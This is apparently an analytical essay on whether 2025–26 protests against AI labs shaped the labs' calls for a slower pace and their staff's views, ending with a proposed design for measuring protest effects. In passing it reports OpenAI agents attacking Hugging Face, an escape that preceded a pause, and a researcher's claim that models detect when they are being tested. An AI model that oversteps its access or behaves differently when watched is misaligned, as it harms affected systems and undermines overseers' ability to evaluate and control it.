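Four weeks later Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry. Nobody marched on a lab in between, but OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became public three days before the essay. The change was smaller than it looks, since Amodei had already signed the staff statement in July, and a company can want everyone to slow down without wanting to go first. Still, whatever persuaded Anthropic to go beyond signing a statement and act in September probably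 happened after mid-August.

The training delay in November is the hardest step to explain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment before training its next generation of models. It therefore delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He added that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Outside pressure is therefore a more plausible cause of this step than of any other step in the table.

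However, other outsiders were also pressing Anthropic that month. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, on 18 November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers complained that Anthropic was racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and cited its decision in February to drop the pause commitment. Anthropic's self-imposed delay directly addresses that complaint. The signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and investors were about to set a price on the company. If criticism did influence Anthropic in November, the statement is a more likely cause than the protest by about a hundred people outside its offices the next day.

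Neither the statement nor the blockade can have caused the delay if Anthropic had already decided on it. Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had decided "recently", and the delay began in November, so managers may have made the decision before both events and even before the tech workers' march of 14 November. Knowing the date of the decision would narrow the list of possible causes more than any other single fact, and Anthropic could publish it without revealing anything about its models.

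### The best case for the protesters

No document links a protest to any of the ten steps, so a serious argument for the protesters' influence has to be indirect. Slowing down once sounded like an odd idea. Axios described it as formerly a campaign of "AI skeptics, academics and local data center opponents", which lab founders and chief scientists later took up. The argument is that the protesters kept the demand alive while the industry ignored it, so when the breach came, executives could adopt a position that people had already heard of. Campaigners against GM crops did something similar before the mad cow scandal made the public receptive.

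Protesters may also have influenced what journalists ask. A journalist can ask a chief executive about a conditional pause in one sentence, and Hassabis said "I think so" at Davos in reply to such a question, though nobody knows whether the hunger strike prompted the question. If journalists asked it at every interview, executives would find it harder to have no answer, and proposing a coordinated slowdown is one way to have one ready.

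A third possibility is a version of the radical flank effect. Amodei distinguished his proposal from a more drastic one when he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A lab can present a slower pace as the sensible middle only if somebody is demanding a full stop, and marchers were among those demanding one.

Other people did the same things earlier or more prominently, which weakens all three arguments. The 2023 open letter had tens of thousands of signatures and popularised the word "pause" before most of the protests happened. The heads of all three labs signed the statement on extinction risk that year, so people could already discuss the danger publicly without the protests. Researchers were also publishing detailed plans for an international slowdown, and Amodei's contrast with halting applies equally to their plans and the protesters' demands.

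The marchers' logic isn't distinctive either. Both they and the labs say that a company cannot safely stop alone and that everyone should stop together. People can easily reach that conclusion on their own by thinking about a race, a situation Axios called a "classic prisoner's dilemma". The labs would be nearly as likely to make the same argument if no executive had ever noticed a protest, so the resemblance has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

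The labs' warnings could even have influenced the protests. By the July march, the Anthropic Institute had already said that the company expected to slow down if others did, so the marchers were asking Anthropic to commit more firmly to something it had already said. In September the lab's warnings also came before the protests, and Coxon's resignation led people to PauseAI UK and then to Downing Street.

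The case against protest influence is stronger than the case for it on each of the ten steps. Six of them, including Amodei's first essay, came more than two weeks after the previous protest. Of the other four, the second pause followed an escape, an obvious trigger, and the training delay followed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which could also explain it. Earlier work by researchers or by the company itself better explains the remaining two, Hassabis's proposal and Pachocki's common limits. The two smallest protests on the list, with about two dozen people each, were held in September and October, when the labs' language was changing fastest.

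The argument that protests made the idea of a coordinated slowdown more familiar is harder to reject, because it could be true even if the dates of the protests and the calls showed no connection. A reasonable estimate is that the protests made no difference to OpenAI's pauses, probably made none to the timing of the essays, and may have made the idea slightly more familiar by the time executives needed it.

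### What the protesters asked for and what the labs did

Whatever led to the labs' calls for slower development, they did not grant the protesters' main demand. The table compares each demand with the closest step any lab had taken by the end of November.

| Demand | Nearest step by a lab | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A promise to pause if every other major lab does (Stop the AI Race) | Pachocki's proposal for common limits | No lab has promised anything |
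| Support in principle for a pause under a treaty (PauseAI UK) | Hassabis's and Amodei's calls for coordination | Both want a slowdown rather than a pause |
| Independent auditors at every company (PauseAI UK) | Outside evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI | The arrangements are voluntary and cover two labs |
| Stop work at once (Guido Reichstadter) | OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's delay | Each was short, and other research continued |
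| A ban on AGI (Stop AI) | Amodei's proposed "speed limits" on self-improving AI | Congress would have to pass them, and they limit speed, not the goal |

Of the labs' commitments, the use of outside auditors most closely matches what protesters demanded. PauseAI UK had asked for independent monitoring in February, and in September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI followed in November with its own outside evaluators, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. But Amodei cited supervisors who work inside banks as his precedent, and the White House had meanwhile recommended similar steps to the whole industry, so the resemblance to PauseAI UK's demand may be coincidental.

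Pachocki's idea resembles a conditional pause but has a different trigger. Developers would agree not to cross a certain level of capability until they had met a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He suggested basing the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, which falls as models improve. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity. A naive comparison would therefore put Anthropic much closer to the limit than OpenAI, even if their models were equally capable. Rivals are unlikely to agree to a limit that restricts one of them sooner than another, although Pachocki did want to use other measurements too.

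OpenAI and Anthropic refused or ignored Stop the AI Race's request for a promise, yet both delayed real work, on their own and at some expense. In Schumaker's terms, the labs produced some output without adopting the policy. This makes it harder to argue that the march succeeded, because a lab responding to the marchers would most naturally have made the promise they asked for, which required only a sentence.

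In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a set of next steps for pacing AI. The essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models.

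People who want a pause disagree about how much the delay matters. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post credited Anthropic with other sacrifices, such as moving many researchers from improving models to making them safe. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

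The group's Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the world needs many years of slowdown and therefore a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow more time for the negotiations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the safety standard Anthropic hopes others will copy is "woefully inadequate", and that the company's race to set it also speeds up the race to superintelligence.

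Amodei did give one condition for stopping, in a parenthesis. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Outsiders could check whether the marchers' condition, that every other lab stops, had been met, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how close its leaders are to believing that they can't build AI safely.

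## Have the protests changed what lab employees think?

Protesters outside a lab want to reach its staff as well as its executives. Michaël Trazzi says the point is to "show up where the employees are". Executives can ignore a few hundred protesters more easily than their own researchers, who are few, hard to replace and able to object from inside.

### Why employees have leverage

In 2019 Demis Hassabis advised AI researchers who disliked a company's plans to "vote with their feet". They were in short supply, he said, so "researchers individually have a lot of power." In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) explains this as bargaining power, which depends on how much each side can harm the other by refusing to agree. An AI company can't keep operating with only a few staff and struggles to find replacements, while staff who leave can earn similar salaries elsewhere. In a small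 British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers.

Employees also have limited bargaining power. Few tech workers belong to a union, and non-disclosure agreements restrict what they can say in public, even after they leave. Belfield also expected universities to train many more AI specialists, which would make each one easier to replace.

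AI may now be a bigger threat to lab employees' leverage. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that models were doing more of the work every month. If that continues, a lab could lose some of its researchers without slowing down much. Many employees also own shares in their company, and a pause would probably make those shares less valuable.

Employees at different labs may need different arguments. Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, from which he resigned in September 2026. Nolan quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, the message on a banner about extinction might be new to people at OpenAI but not to people at Anthropic.

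Anthropic's staff would need a reason to think they could stop when their rivals won't. The conditional pause gives them one, because it requires everyone to stop together. Protesters outside OpenAI in March 2026 chanted and chalked "Quit your job!", but a worried employee can reply that someone less careful would take the job.

### What people saw at the doors

The only direct claim that a protest affected staff comes from Trazzi, who says that DeepMind employees gave his 2025 hunger strike internal support. He doesn't say in his post how many employees supported him or what they did. The claim is believable, since any company that size probably has a few sympathisers, but they may have agreed with him before the strike.

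Protesters also hear from an unrepresentative group of employees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office has 1,000 staff and 30 of them already support a pause. Ten of the 30 stop to say so, and five of the other 970 stop to argue. Two-thirds of the 15 employees the protesters meet support a pause, although only 3% of the office does and nobody has changed their mind.

Reporters have the opposite problem, because they mostly see people who don't stop. At the protest over OpenAI's military contract on 3 March 2026, Platformer's reporter watched a handful of people, presumably employees, walk in and out "studiously avoiding eye contact". They may have disliked the protesters, felt embarrassed or been in a hurry, but people who agreed with the protesters might have behaved the same way.

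The largest marches on the labs in 2026 were all on Saturdays, when most employees were probably at home. Saturdays help turnout but are a poor choice for reaching employees. The hunger strikers sat outside on working days, so staff had many more chances to talk to them. If any of the protests changed employees' minds, the hunger strikes are the most likely to have done so.

Tech workers joined the protests with their own march on 14 November 2026, but most tech workers are not employed by frontier labs. Any lab employees who marched had presumably made up their minds already. The march could still have influenced colleagues who heard about it afterwards, but nobody has published evidence on whether it did.

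Some protests may have turned employees against the movement. OpenAI employees who remember the order to shelter in place in November 2025, or the arrest outside their building after the attack on Sam Altman's house, may be less willing to listen to peaceful protesters, though nobody has measured this.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The best evidence of what lab employees think is a statement published on 28 July 2026, 17 days after the July march, with more than 1,100 of their signatures. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the full text. The signers warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace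 the frontier of automated AI development".

The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The marchers want a promise from chief executives, whereas the signers want a way to slow everyone down if it becomes necessary, so someone could sign the statement and still refuse the marchers' demand.

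The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list that evening, with 1,134 names, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Mowshowitz reproduces Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of each company's staff who had signed, based on LinkedIn staff numbers. The table shows both alongside the main protests that had taken place at each company's offices.

| Company | Signers on 28 July | Estimated share of staff | Main earlier protests at its offices |
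|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Hunger strike in 2025; marches in March and July 2026 |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Pickets and blockades since 2024; four protests in 2026 |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | Picket and hunger strikes in 2025; marches in February and July 2026 |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate | London march in February 2026 |

The table shows no pattern of more signers at companies with more protests. Other things being equal, we would expect one if protests had done much to persuade staff. Google's share is the lowest of the three, even though two men fasted outside DeepMind. Mowshowitz also notes that xAI was conspicuously missing, although the March protest included a stop there.

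But other things are far from equal, because Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI. The percentages are also rough, because Trask counted signers by searching the web page for company names, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff. Comparing DeepMind's London staff with its staff elsewhere would be fairer, but the list doesn't give people's offices.

Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki signed the statement, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so it was not a staff rebellion. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Some employees may have signed because their bosses had.

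Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. Employees who won't put their names to something their own company supports are unlikely to talk to protesters in front of a camera, so their silence outside is weak evidence of their opinions. The total had risen to 1,324 by early August, according to the blogger Simon Willison. But most employees did not sign, and nobody knows how many of them disagreed, didn't care or never saw it.

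### Did any signer credit the protests?

Seventy signers added public comments, none of which mentions a protest, a march or a hunger strike. Many describe their own work. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that after three years of testing what AI can do, the recent pace had still been a shock. Alex Cloud of Anthropic used to write code and now only gives Claude instructions. Two commenters cite Hassabis.

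Like the labs' own silence about protesters, this is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a share *p* of the 70 had been influenced by protests, and each of those people had a one in ten chance of saying so. Then:

chance that nobody mentions a protest = (1 − 0.1 × *p*)⁷⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 42%. The comments therefore make it unlikely that protests influenced most of these people, but a quarter of them could easily have been influenced without anyone mentioning it. Only one commenter mentioned the Hugging Face breach, although OpenAI had disclosed it a week earlier. The comments are arguments addressed to the public and the government, and few explain what changed the commenter's mind.

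The idea behind the statement cannot have come from the July march, though the march might have prompted some people to sign. In the passage that Sloan quoted, which predates the march, the Anthropic Institute also said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" and offered to help build the systems this would need. The statement calls for nearly the same thing. When Anthropic endorsed it, the company cited its own June research, which it said showed the need for such tools.

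David Krueger, a computer scientist who had joined the protest outside OpenAI in March, didn't credit the protests either. He told Nolan that many signers probably had "a general sense of uneasiness" that came from several causes, then discussed AI systems that improve themselves or pursue the wrong goals. As a protester, he had more reason than most people to mention the protests if he thought they had mattered.

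At least one signer, Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic, had set out his views before the San Francisco marches began. He referred readers to an essay on restraining AI development dated 19 March, two days before the first march. The hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices came earlier, so the date doesn't rule out that the strike influenced him.

The letter's organisers avoided the protesters' vocabulary. Mowshowitz thinks the letter gained signatures by distinguishing "pacing" from terms such as "pause" and "shutdown". One OpenAI employee who signed, known online as viemccoy, wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping" and called the letter the first of its kind that seemed reasonable. Nate Soares, who wants a much stronger response, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. The marchers' demand would probably have attracted far fewer signatures.

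Some signers nevertheless hold views close to the marchers'. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the labs must coordinate to slow down to survive, and Luke Bennett of Anthropic saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". David Clyde, also of OpenAI, was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly designed attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. On a generous reading, about five of the 70 comments call for a slowdown now or soon.

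### Surveys and resignations

No published survey has asked the staff of frontier labs whether they support a conditional pause or what they think of the protesters. The closest is one by Coventry University and AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who speak out. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Microsoft's AI division, and asks what stops people from raising concerns and how their employers handle them. The answers could show whether employees feel free to speak, but not what they think of the protests.

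A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, done before PauseAI existed, gives a rough baseline. The typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10% chance when the question specified humans losing control of AI as the cause. Most respondents probably didn't work at a frontier lab, but their answers show that many experts were worried before anyone protested outside one.

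Resignations give a clearer view of individual motives, because people who resign in public usually explain why. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he left because models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win was growing. He also said that models now detect when researchers are testing them. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and so gave them up, which makes his stated reasons more credible. Neither Nolan's nor Axios' account of his decision mentions a protest. His name was also on the July statement, so he had publicly shown concern roughly six weeks before he left.

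Two colleagues backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Junior and senior staff walk past the same protesters, so a difference in how worried they are suggests that worry comes mainly from what people learn at work. But the difference may also arise because senior staff joined earlier, when the company attracted more worried people.

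Another Anthropic researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had resigned with a warning that the world was "in peril". According to Landymore's *Doom and Gloom*, Sharma's letter contained a lot of poetry but few specifics. It is too vague to be evidence for or against an effect of the protests.

### Protest from inside

Employees have changed what their companies do before. Google gave up Project Maven, the Pentagon drone contract, in June 2018, two months after employees wrote a letter opposing it. Google published a set of AI principles the same month, and in October it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract.

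The table compares some of the other cases Belfield describes with the protests outside the labs. It compares them by what the protesters could withhold.

| Action | Who took part | What they could withhold | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, April 2018 | 50 researchers | Collaboration | KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons |
| Letter against Project Maven, April 2018 | About 3,000 Google employees at first | Their work | Google let the contract end |
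| Google walkout over sexual harassment, November 2018 | 20,000 employees and contractors | A day's work, and more if they continued | It helped to end forced arbitration for full-time staff |
| Hunger strikes and marches, 2025 and 2026 | Mostly outsiders | Nothing the labs need | No promise of a conditional pause |

Google's employees also had an easier goal than lab employees who want a pause. Belfield treats military AI as a case in which the government, managers and employees each have a veto, so Google's staff only had to refuse. Labs are already training new models, so employees who want a pause need their managers to agree to stop, and under the marchers' condition every rival's managers must agree too. Employees could still slow their own lab by resigning in large numbers, but its competitors would carry on and might hire them.

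Employees do not always get their way, even on a single contract. In February 2026, more than 160 people at Google, and others at OpenAI, signed a letter urging their companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their AI for surveillance of American citizens or for autonomous weapons (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). OpenAI signed a contract anyway, then reportedly reopened talks to add more safeguards.

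Platformer's article on the protest at OpenAI quotes a leaked memo in which Amodei claimed that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because its leaders "cared about placating employees". Amodei was in a bitter dispute at the time, and he later apologised for the memo's tone and called it out of date. But if he was even partly right, OpenAI's managers were thinking about their staff when they negotiated. Platformer instead linked the new talks to OpenAI's failure to reassure the public. Concern about either staff or the public is a more plausible reason for the new talks than the protest, which involved three dozen people.

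Employees can also let one another know that they share a concern, which is hard for outsiders to do. The organisers of the February letter argued that the Pentagon's approach "only works if none of us know where the others stand". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement partly to help people learn that others shared the concern. A hunger strike could do the same on a small scale if two worried employees met while talking to the striker. Trazzi's supporters inside DeepMind might know whether that happened.

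Outside campaigns can still help bring about later action inside a company. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formally launched in early 2013, five years before the Maven letter, and Belfield considers the launch a key moment in bringing AI researchers together on the issue. But many of the campaign's members were AI researchers themselves. They talked to diplomats and organised open letters, including one in 2015 that some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed. By 2018, many Google employees could therefore have heard the case against military AI from people in their own field.

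## How could the next protest be measured better?

Nobody recorded what lab employees thought before any of the marches, or how likely each lab was to change its position anyway. Researchers can't recover most of this afterwards, so they need to start before the protest. Three or four people working part-time for about eight months could study a march on one lab. They should first write down what they will measure and what result would count as an effect, then pre-register the plan by posting it on a public registry that dates it.

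| Part of the study | When to start | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press counts | Any time, from archives | A week with unusually many articles about slowing AI down | Whether anyone at a lab read them |
| Log of labs' statements | Two months before | A change of position that forecasters thought unlikely | Changes that a lab keeps private |
| New members | Two months before | A jump of more than half in weekly sign-ups | A slow rise over a year |
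| Staff surveys | Two weeks before | A swing of about 20 points | The smaller swings that a march might plausibly cause |
| Interviews | After any change | Dates, documents and rival causes | Influence that people don't notice or won't admit |

### Comparing press coverage with ordinary weeks

A march nearly always gets some coverage, so counting articles about it would nearly always show an increase over ordinary days. A better measure is the share of all AI articles, in a fixed list of outlets, that discuss slowing or pausing AI. That share stays flat if articles about the march merely replace others on that subject.

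The count should run from two days before the protest to four days after it. Coverage can start early, as when Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) appeared two days before the October walkout. This seven-day window also contains each weekday once, so researchers can compare a Saturday march with any other date.

They then repeat the count for several hundred placebo dates, as Madestam and colleagues did with rain, and calculate:

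p = (1 + placebo weeks with at least as high a share) ÷ (1 + all placebo weeks)

This p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a week like this if the protest did nothing. If 11 of 400 placebo weeks matched the real one, the p-value would be 12 ÷ 401, or 3%. The lowest possible value is 1 ÷ 401, or 0.25%. Both figures are less exact than they look, because the 400 placebo weeks start on consecutive dates and so cover only about 57 separate weeks.

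The method also assumes that ordinary news behaves in much the same way throughout the period. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025), a survey of methods for studying very few cases, states this condition and adds that the effects of one day's news must fade. AI news in 2026 breaks the first condition, since talk of slowing down became far more common after July. Researchers can partly fix this by measuring the difference between each week's share and that of the previous four weeks.

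An archive's news sources can also change. The protest database that Cantoni and colleagues used greatly expanded its sources in 2014, and they had to replace a year of counts with estimates. Using a fixed list of outlets avoids most of this problem.

The analysis should treat days with an AI incident separately, because activists often protest in response to one. The plan should define an incident in advance, for example as a lab disclosing a security breach or a senior researcher resigning with a public warning. It should also treat the week after an incident separately. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, and eight days later Fortune (2026) was still discussing whether it had crossed OpenAI's own "critical" threshold.

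A protest in an incident week should be compared only with other incident weeks. Leaving those weeks out of the placebo group would make the protest look responsible for the incident's coverage. But if the year had only nine other incident weeks, the lowest possible p-value would be 1 ÷ 10, so press counts couldn't give a statistically significant result for a single protest that followed an incident, however much coverage it got.

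Even in a quiet week, a small march might not stand out. Suppose the chosen outlets usually run ten articles a week about slowing AI down. By chance, they would run 16 or more in about 5% of weeks, so the march would have to add six, which is as many as the March 2026 march in San Francisco seems to have produced across all outlets. News also comes in bursts, so the number needed would be higher still. Pooling seven marches lowers it to about two extra articles per march, so the same team should use the same outlets and definitions for every march in a year.

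### Logging what the labs have already said

The argument over whether Demis Hassabis moved towards a conditional pause at Davos is hard to settle because nobody had written down his position beforehand. A log would record the date and exact words of each lab's latest statement on pausing, and the smallest change that would count as movement. It might have looked like this at the end of November 2026:

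| Lab | Position on record | Smallest change that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked if he would advocate a pause that everyone joined | A promise that DeepMind itself would pause |
| Anthropic | It expects that it would slow down or pause if others verifiably did; Dario Amodei calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable" | "Expect" becomes "commit" |
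| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki has proposed common limits on development | The company promises to observe a limit if its rivals do |
| xAI | Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's call for a slower pace | A company statement that it would pause if others did |

After the march, two people with no role in the campaign should judge each new statement against the log. They should see the statements without dates, so they don't know which came before the march.

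The log shows whether a lab made a change, but not whether it would have done so without the march. To estimate that, the team can ask about ten independent forecasters for the odds that each lab makes the listed change within 60 days if nobody marches. The forecasters should answer before the organisers announce the march, since the announcement might have an effect. They should also give separate odds that assume a serious incident happens during those 60 days. Otherwise, the team might credit the march with a concession that a breach caused.

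Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecasters give a lab a 5% chance of moving, and that an effective march would raise this to 20%. If the lab moves, the likelihood ratio in favour of the march being effective is 20 ÷ 5, or 4. If it doesn't, the ratio is 80 ÷ 95, about 0.84. The lab will probably not move, so the team will probably learn very little from one march.

A year of marches could show more than a single march. If forecasters' probabilities for ten marches add up to two expected changes, six or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, but four or more about 14% of the time. This calculation assumes the changes are independent, but in the summer of 2026 several labs shifted after the same breach. A cluster like that should count as roughly one change.

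The team can also email every lab's press office a week before the march and a week after it, asking both times whether the lab would pause if every other major lab did. Otherwise the log depends on what reporters happen to ask. Most offices will probably ignore both emails, but if a lab answers only the second, the team can record that as a change.

### Following new members for six months

The group should ask every new member how they first heard of it and, separately, what made them join that day. Someone may have heard of PauseAI from a friend a year ago and joined because of a march, or the reverse. The questions should be open, because people will tick "protest" if it is at the top of a list of options. The group should ask them all year round, so that it can use the number of people who credit a protest in weeks without one to judge how much to discount the answers in weeks with one.

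Sign-up totals provide a check that doesn't rely on memory. If a group averages 25 new members a week, chance alone will move the total by up to about ten in most weeks. The march would need to bring in about 15 extra members, a rise of 60%, for the group to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect.

The group should then use attendance lists to record what each member does for six months, rather than asking them, because people who say they will act often don't. Even with good lists, the group can detect only large differences when there are few newcomers. With about 40 people who joined through a march and 40 who joined some other way, it could distinguish a 50% return rate from a 20% one, but not from a 40% one.

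These comparisons still can't separate the effect of marching from existing differences between people who march and people who don't. A randomized experiment could, and PauseAI UK has had enough supporters to run one since sign-ups surged in September 2026. Before the next march, it could leave 4,000 of those supporters, chosen at random, off the invitation list, then compare the share of invited and uninvited supporters who are active six months later.

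Suppose that 5% of those invited march, and that marching turns a fifth of them into regulars who would otherwise have drifted away. If 2% of the uninvited are active after six months, about 3% of the invited will be. Detecting that difference takes about 3,800 people in each group. With a list of 20,000, the organisers would lose perhaps a fifth of the marchers who would have come from it. The experiment would also understate the effect, because some uninvited people would hear about the march elsewhere. Still, of the designs here, it could show most clearly that a protest creates activists.

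### Surveying a lab's staff

Employees are the hardest group to survey, because many fear the consequences of speaking. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern. As reasons for staying silent, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

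In the same survey, 72% said they would support a memorandum to pause AI capability. That figure can't serve as a baseline for Anthropic or OpenAI unless the survey reports how many respondents work there and how it recruited them. People who answer a marketing agency's questionnaire may differ greatly from the staff of one lab.

A survey around a march should be anonymous and very short. It shouldn't ask for job titles or teams, which could identify people, but it needs some check that respondents work at the lab. For its survey of lab staff, AIWI relies on recruiting through verified channels. It also promises not to rank companies, which gives staff less reason to make their employer look good.

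*Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, a questionnaire about British climate groups, is a useful model. It has separate seven-point questions about the activists, their goals and their activities, and it also covers how much people have heard about each campaign. A version for AI lab protests could put the question about the conditional pause before any mention of protesters, so that dislike of them doesn't affect the answer. Adding an invented protest to the list would show how many people claim to have heard of a protest that never happened.

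The number of people needed depends on the size of the change. Researchers usually want 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the expected size, and only a 5% chance of reporting a change when there was none. For two separate groups, one asked before the march and one after:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who support a pause before and after. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 50% to 55%:

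7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

For a rise from 50% to 60%:

7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385

Two surveys of the same company will differ a little even if nobody has changed their mind, because different people happen to answer. With 1,560 people in each survey, chance will usually produce a gap of less than 3.5 points, and a real rise of five points will produce a larger gap than that about four times in five. With 385 people in each, chance can produce a gap of seven points, so only a bigger rise would stand out. To detect a rise half as large, researchers need roughly four times as many people.

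These numbers are far out of reach. Even the July statement had only about 1,200 signers from all the leading labs combined when Axios reported on it. Anthropic has about 5,400 employees, judging by the estimated share of its staff who signed, so two groups of 1,560 would take more than half of them. If 100 people answer each survey, the team could reliably detect only a rise of about 20 points or more, which no march is likely to cause.

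Surveying the same people before and after a protest makes a change in opinion easier to detect, because each person's second answer is compared with their first. Suppose 10% of staff move towards supporting a pause and 5% move away, a net rise of five points. Detecting this would take about 470 people asked twice, instead of 3,120 asked once. But the team would have to match each person's two answers, and employees might not trust a survey that links their answers. Employees could each put a private code word on both surveys so the team can match them, though some will forget it.

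National surveys can also be too small to detect a protest's effect reliably. In the spring of 2022, Social Change Lab had YouGov survey about 2,000 British people before Just Stop Oil's first big protests, another 2,000 during them and another 2,000 near their end. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK* reports that people became slightly more willing to take part in environmental activism, by 0.07 standard deviations. Each survey would need about 3,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small.

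Running three surveys helped separate the effects of the protests from those of other news. A major United Nations climate report and a new British energy strategy came out between the first two surveys. People's willingness to talk about the environment rose between the second and third, when Social Change Lab knew of no other major climate event. The study of AI lab protests would benefit from a third survey for the same reason.

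Opinion at the labs was also changing without any march. On 2 October 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a revolt inside their own companies. Anyone comparing surveys from before and after the rally at OpenAI on 20 October could easily have mistaken the effects of that revolt for effects of the rally. The usual remedy is to survey, over the same period, a lab that had no protest and subtract its change. But that adds a second set of random errors, which doubles the number of people needed per group. Detecting a five-point effect would then take about 12,500 answers across four groups.

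### Why five labs are too few

Comparing labs creates a second problem that more survey answers can't solve. Suppose activists march on one of five labs, and support for a pause then rises more there than at the other four. If the march had no effect, each lab was equally likely to have the largest rise, so this result would occur by chance one time in five, a p-value of 0.2. Surveying every employee at all five labs would not lower that p-value, because there would still be only five labs to compare.

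lowest possible p-value = 1 ÷ number of labs

With 20 labs in total, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05. Alvarez and colleagues recommend at least 20 comparison units besides the affected one, which brings the minimum just below 0.05, but there are fewer than 20 frontier labs.

The calculation also assumes that, without the march, each of the five labs would have been equally likely to have the largest rise. Anthropic hires more people who worry about AI, so its staff may react more strongly to any bad news. Staff at OpenAI also hear about a march on Anthropic, which shrinks the difference between the two labs.

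Researchers can hide the problem without meaning to. They might compare the targeted lab only with the other four, none of which had a larger rise, so the p-value appears to be zero. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) notes that researchers sometimes make this comparison implicitly when they call a result significant. They might also use a standard statistical test, which can't estimate how much a single lab's result would normally vary. In a simulation by Alvarez and colleagues with one treated unit, 100 untreated units and no real effect, a standard test gave a false alarm 84% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

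One partial solution is for activists to protest at three labs out of six. There are 20 ways to choose three labs from six, so the lowest possible p-value in a test that looks only for a rise is 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (Hagemann, 2018) found that a test of this general kind performs well with as few as three affected and three unaffected groups, provided each group is large. A survey would therefore need answers from many staff at each lab.

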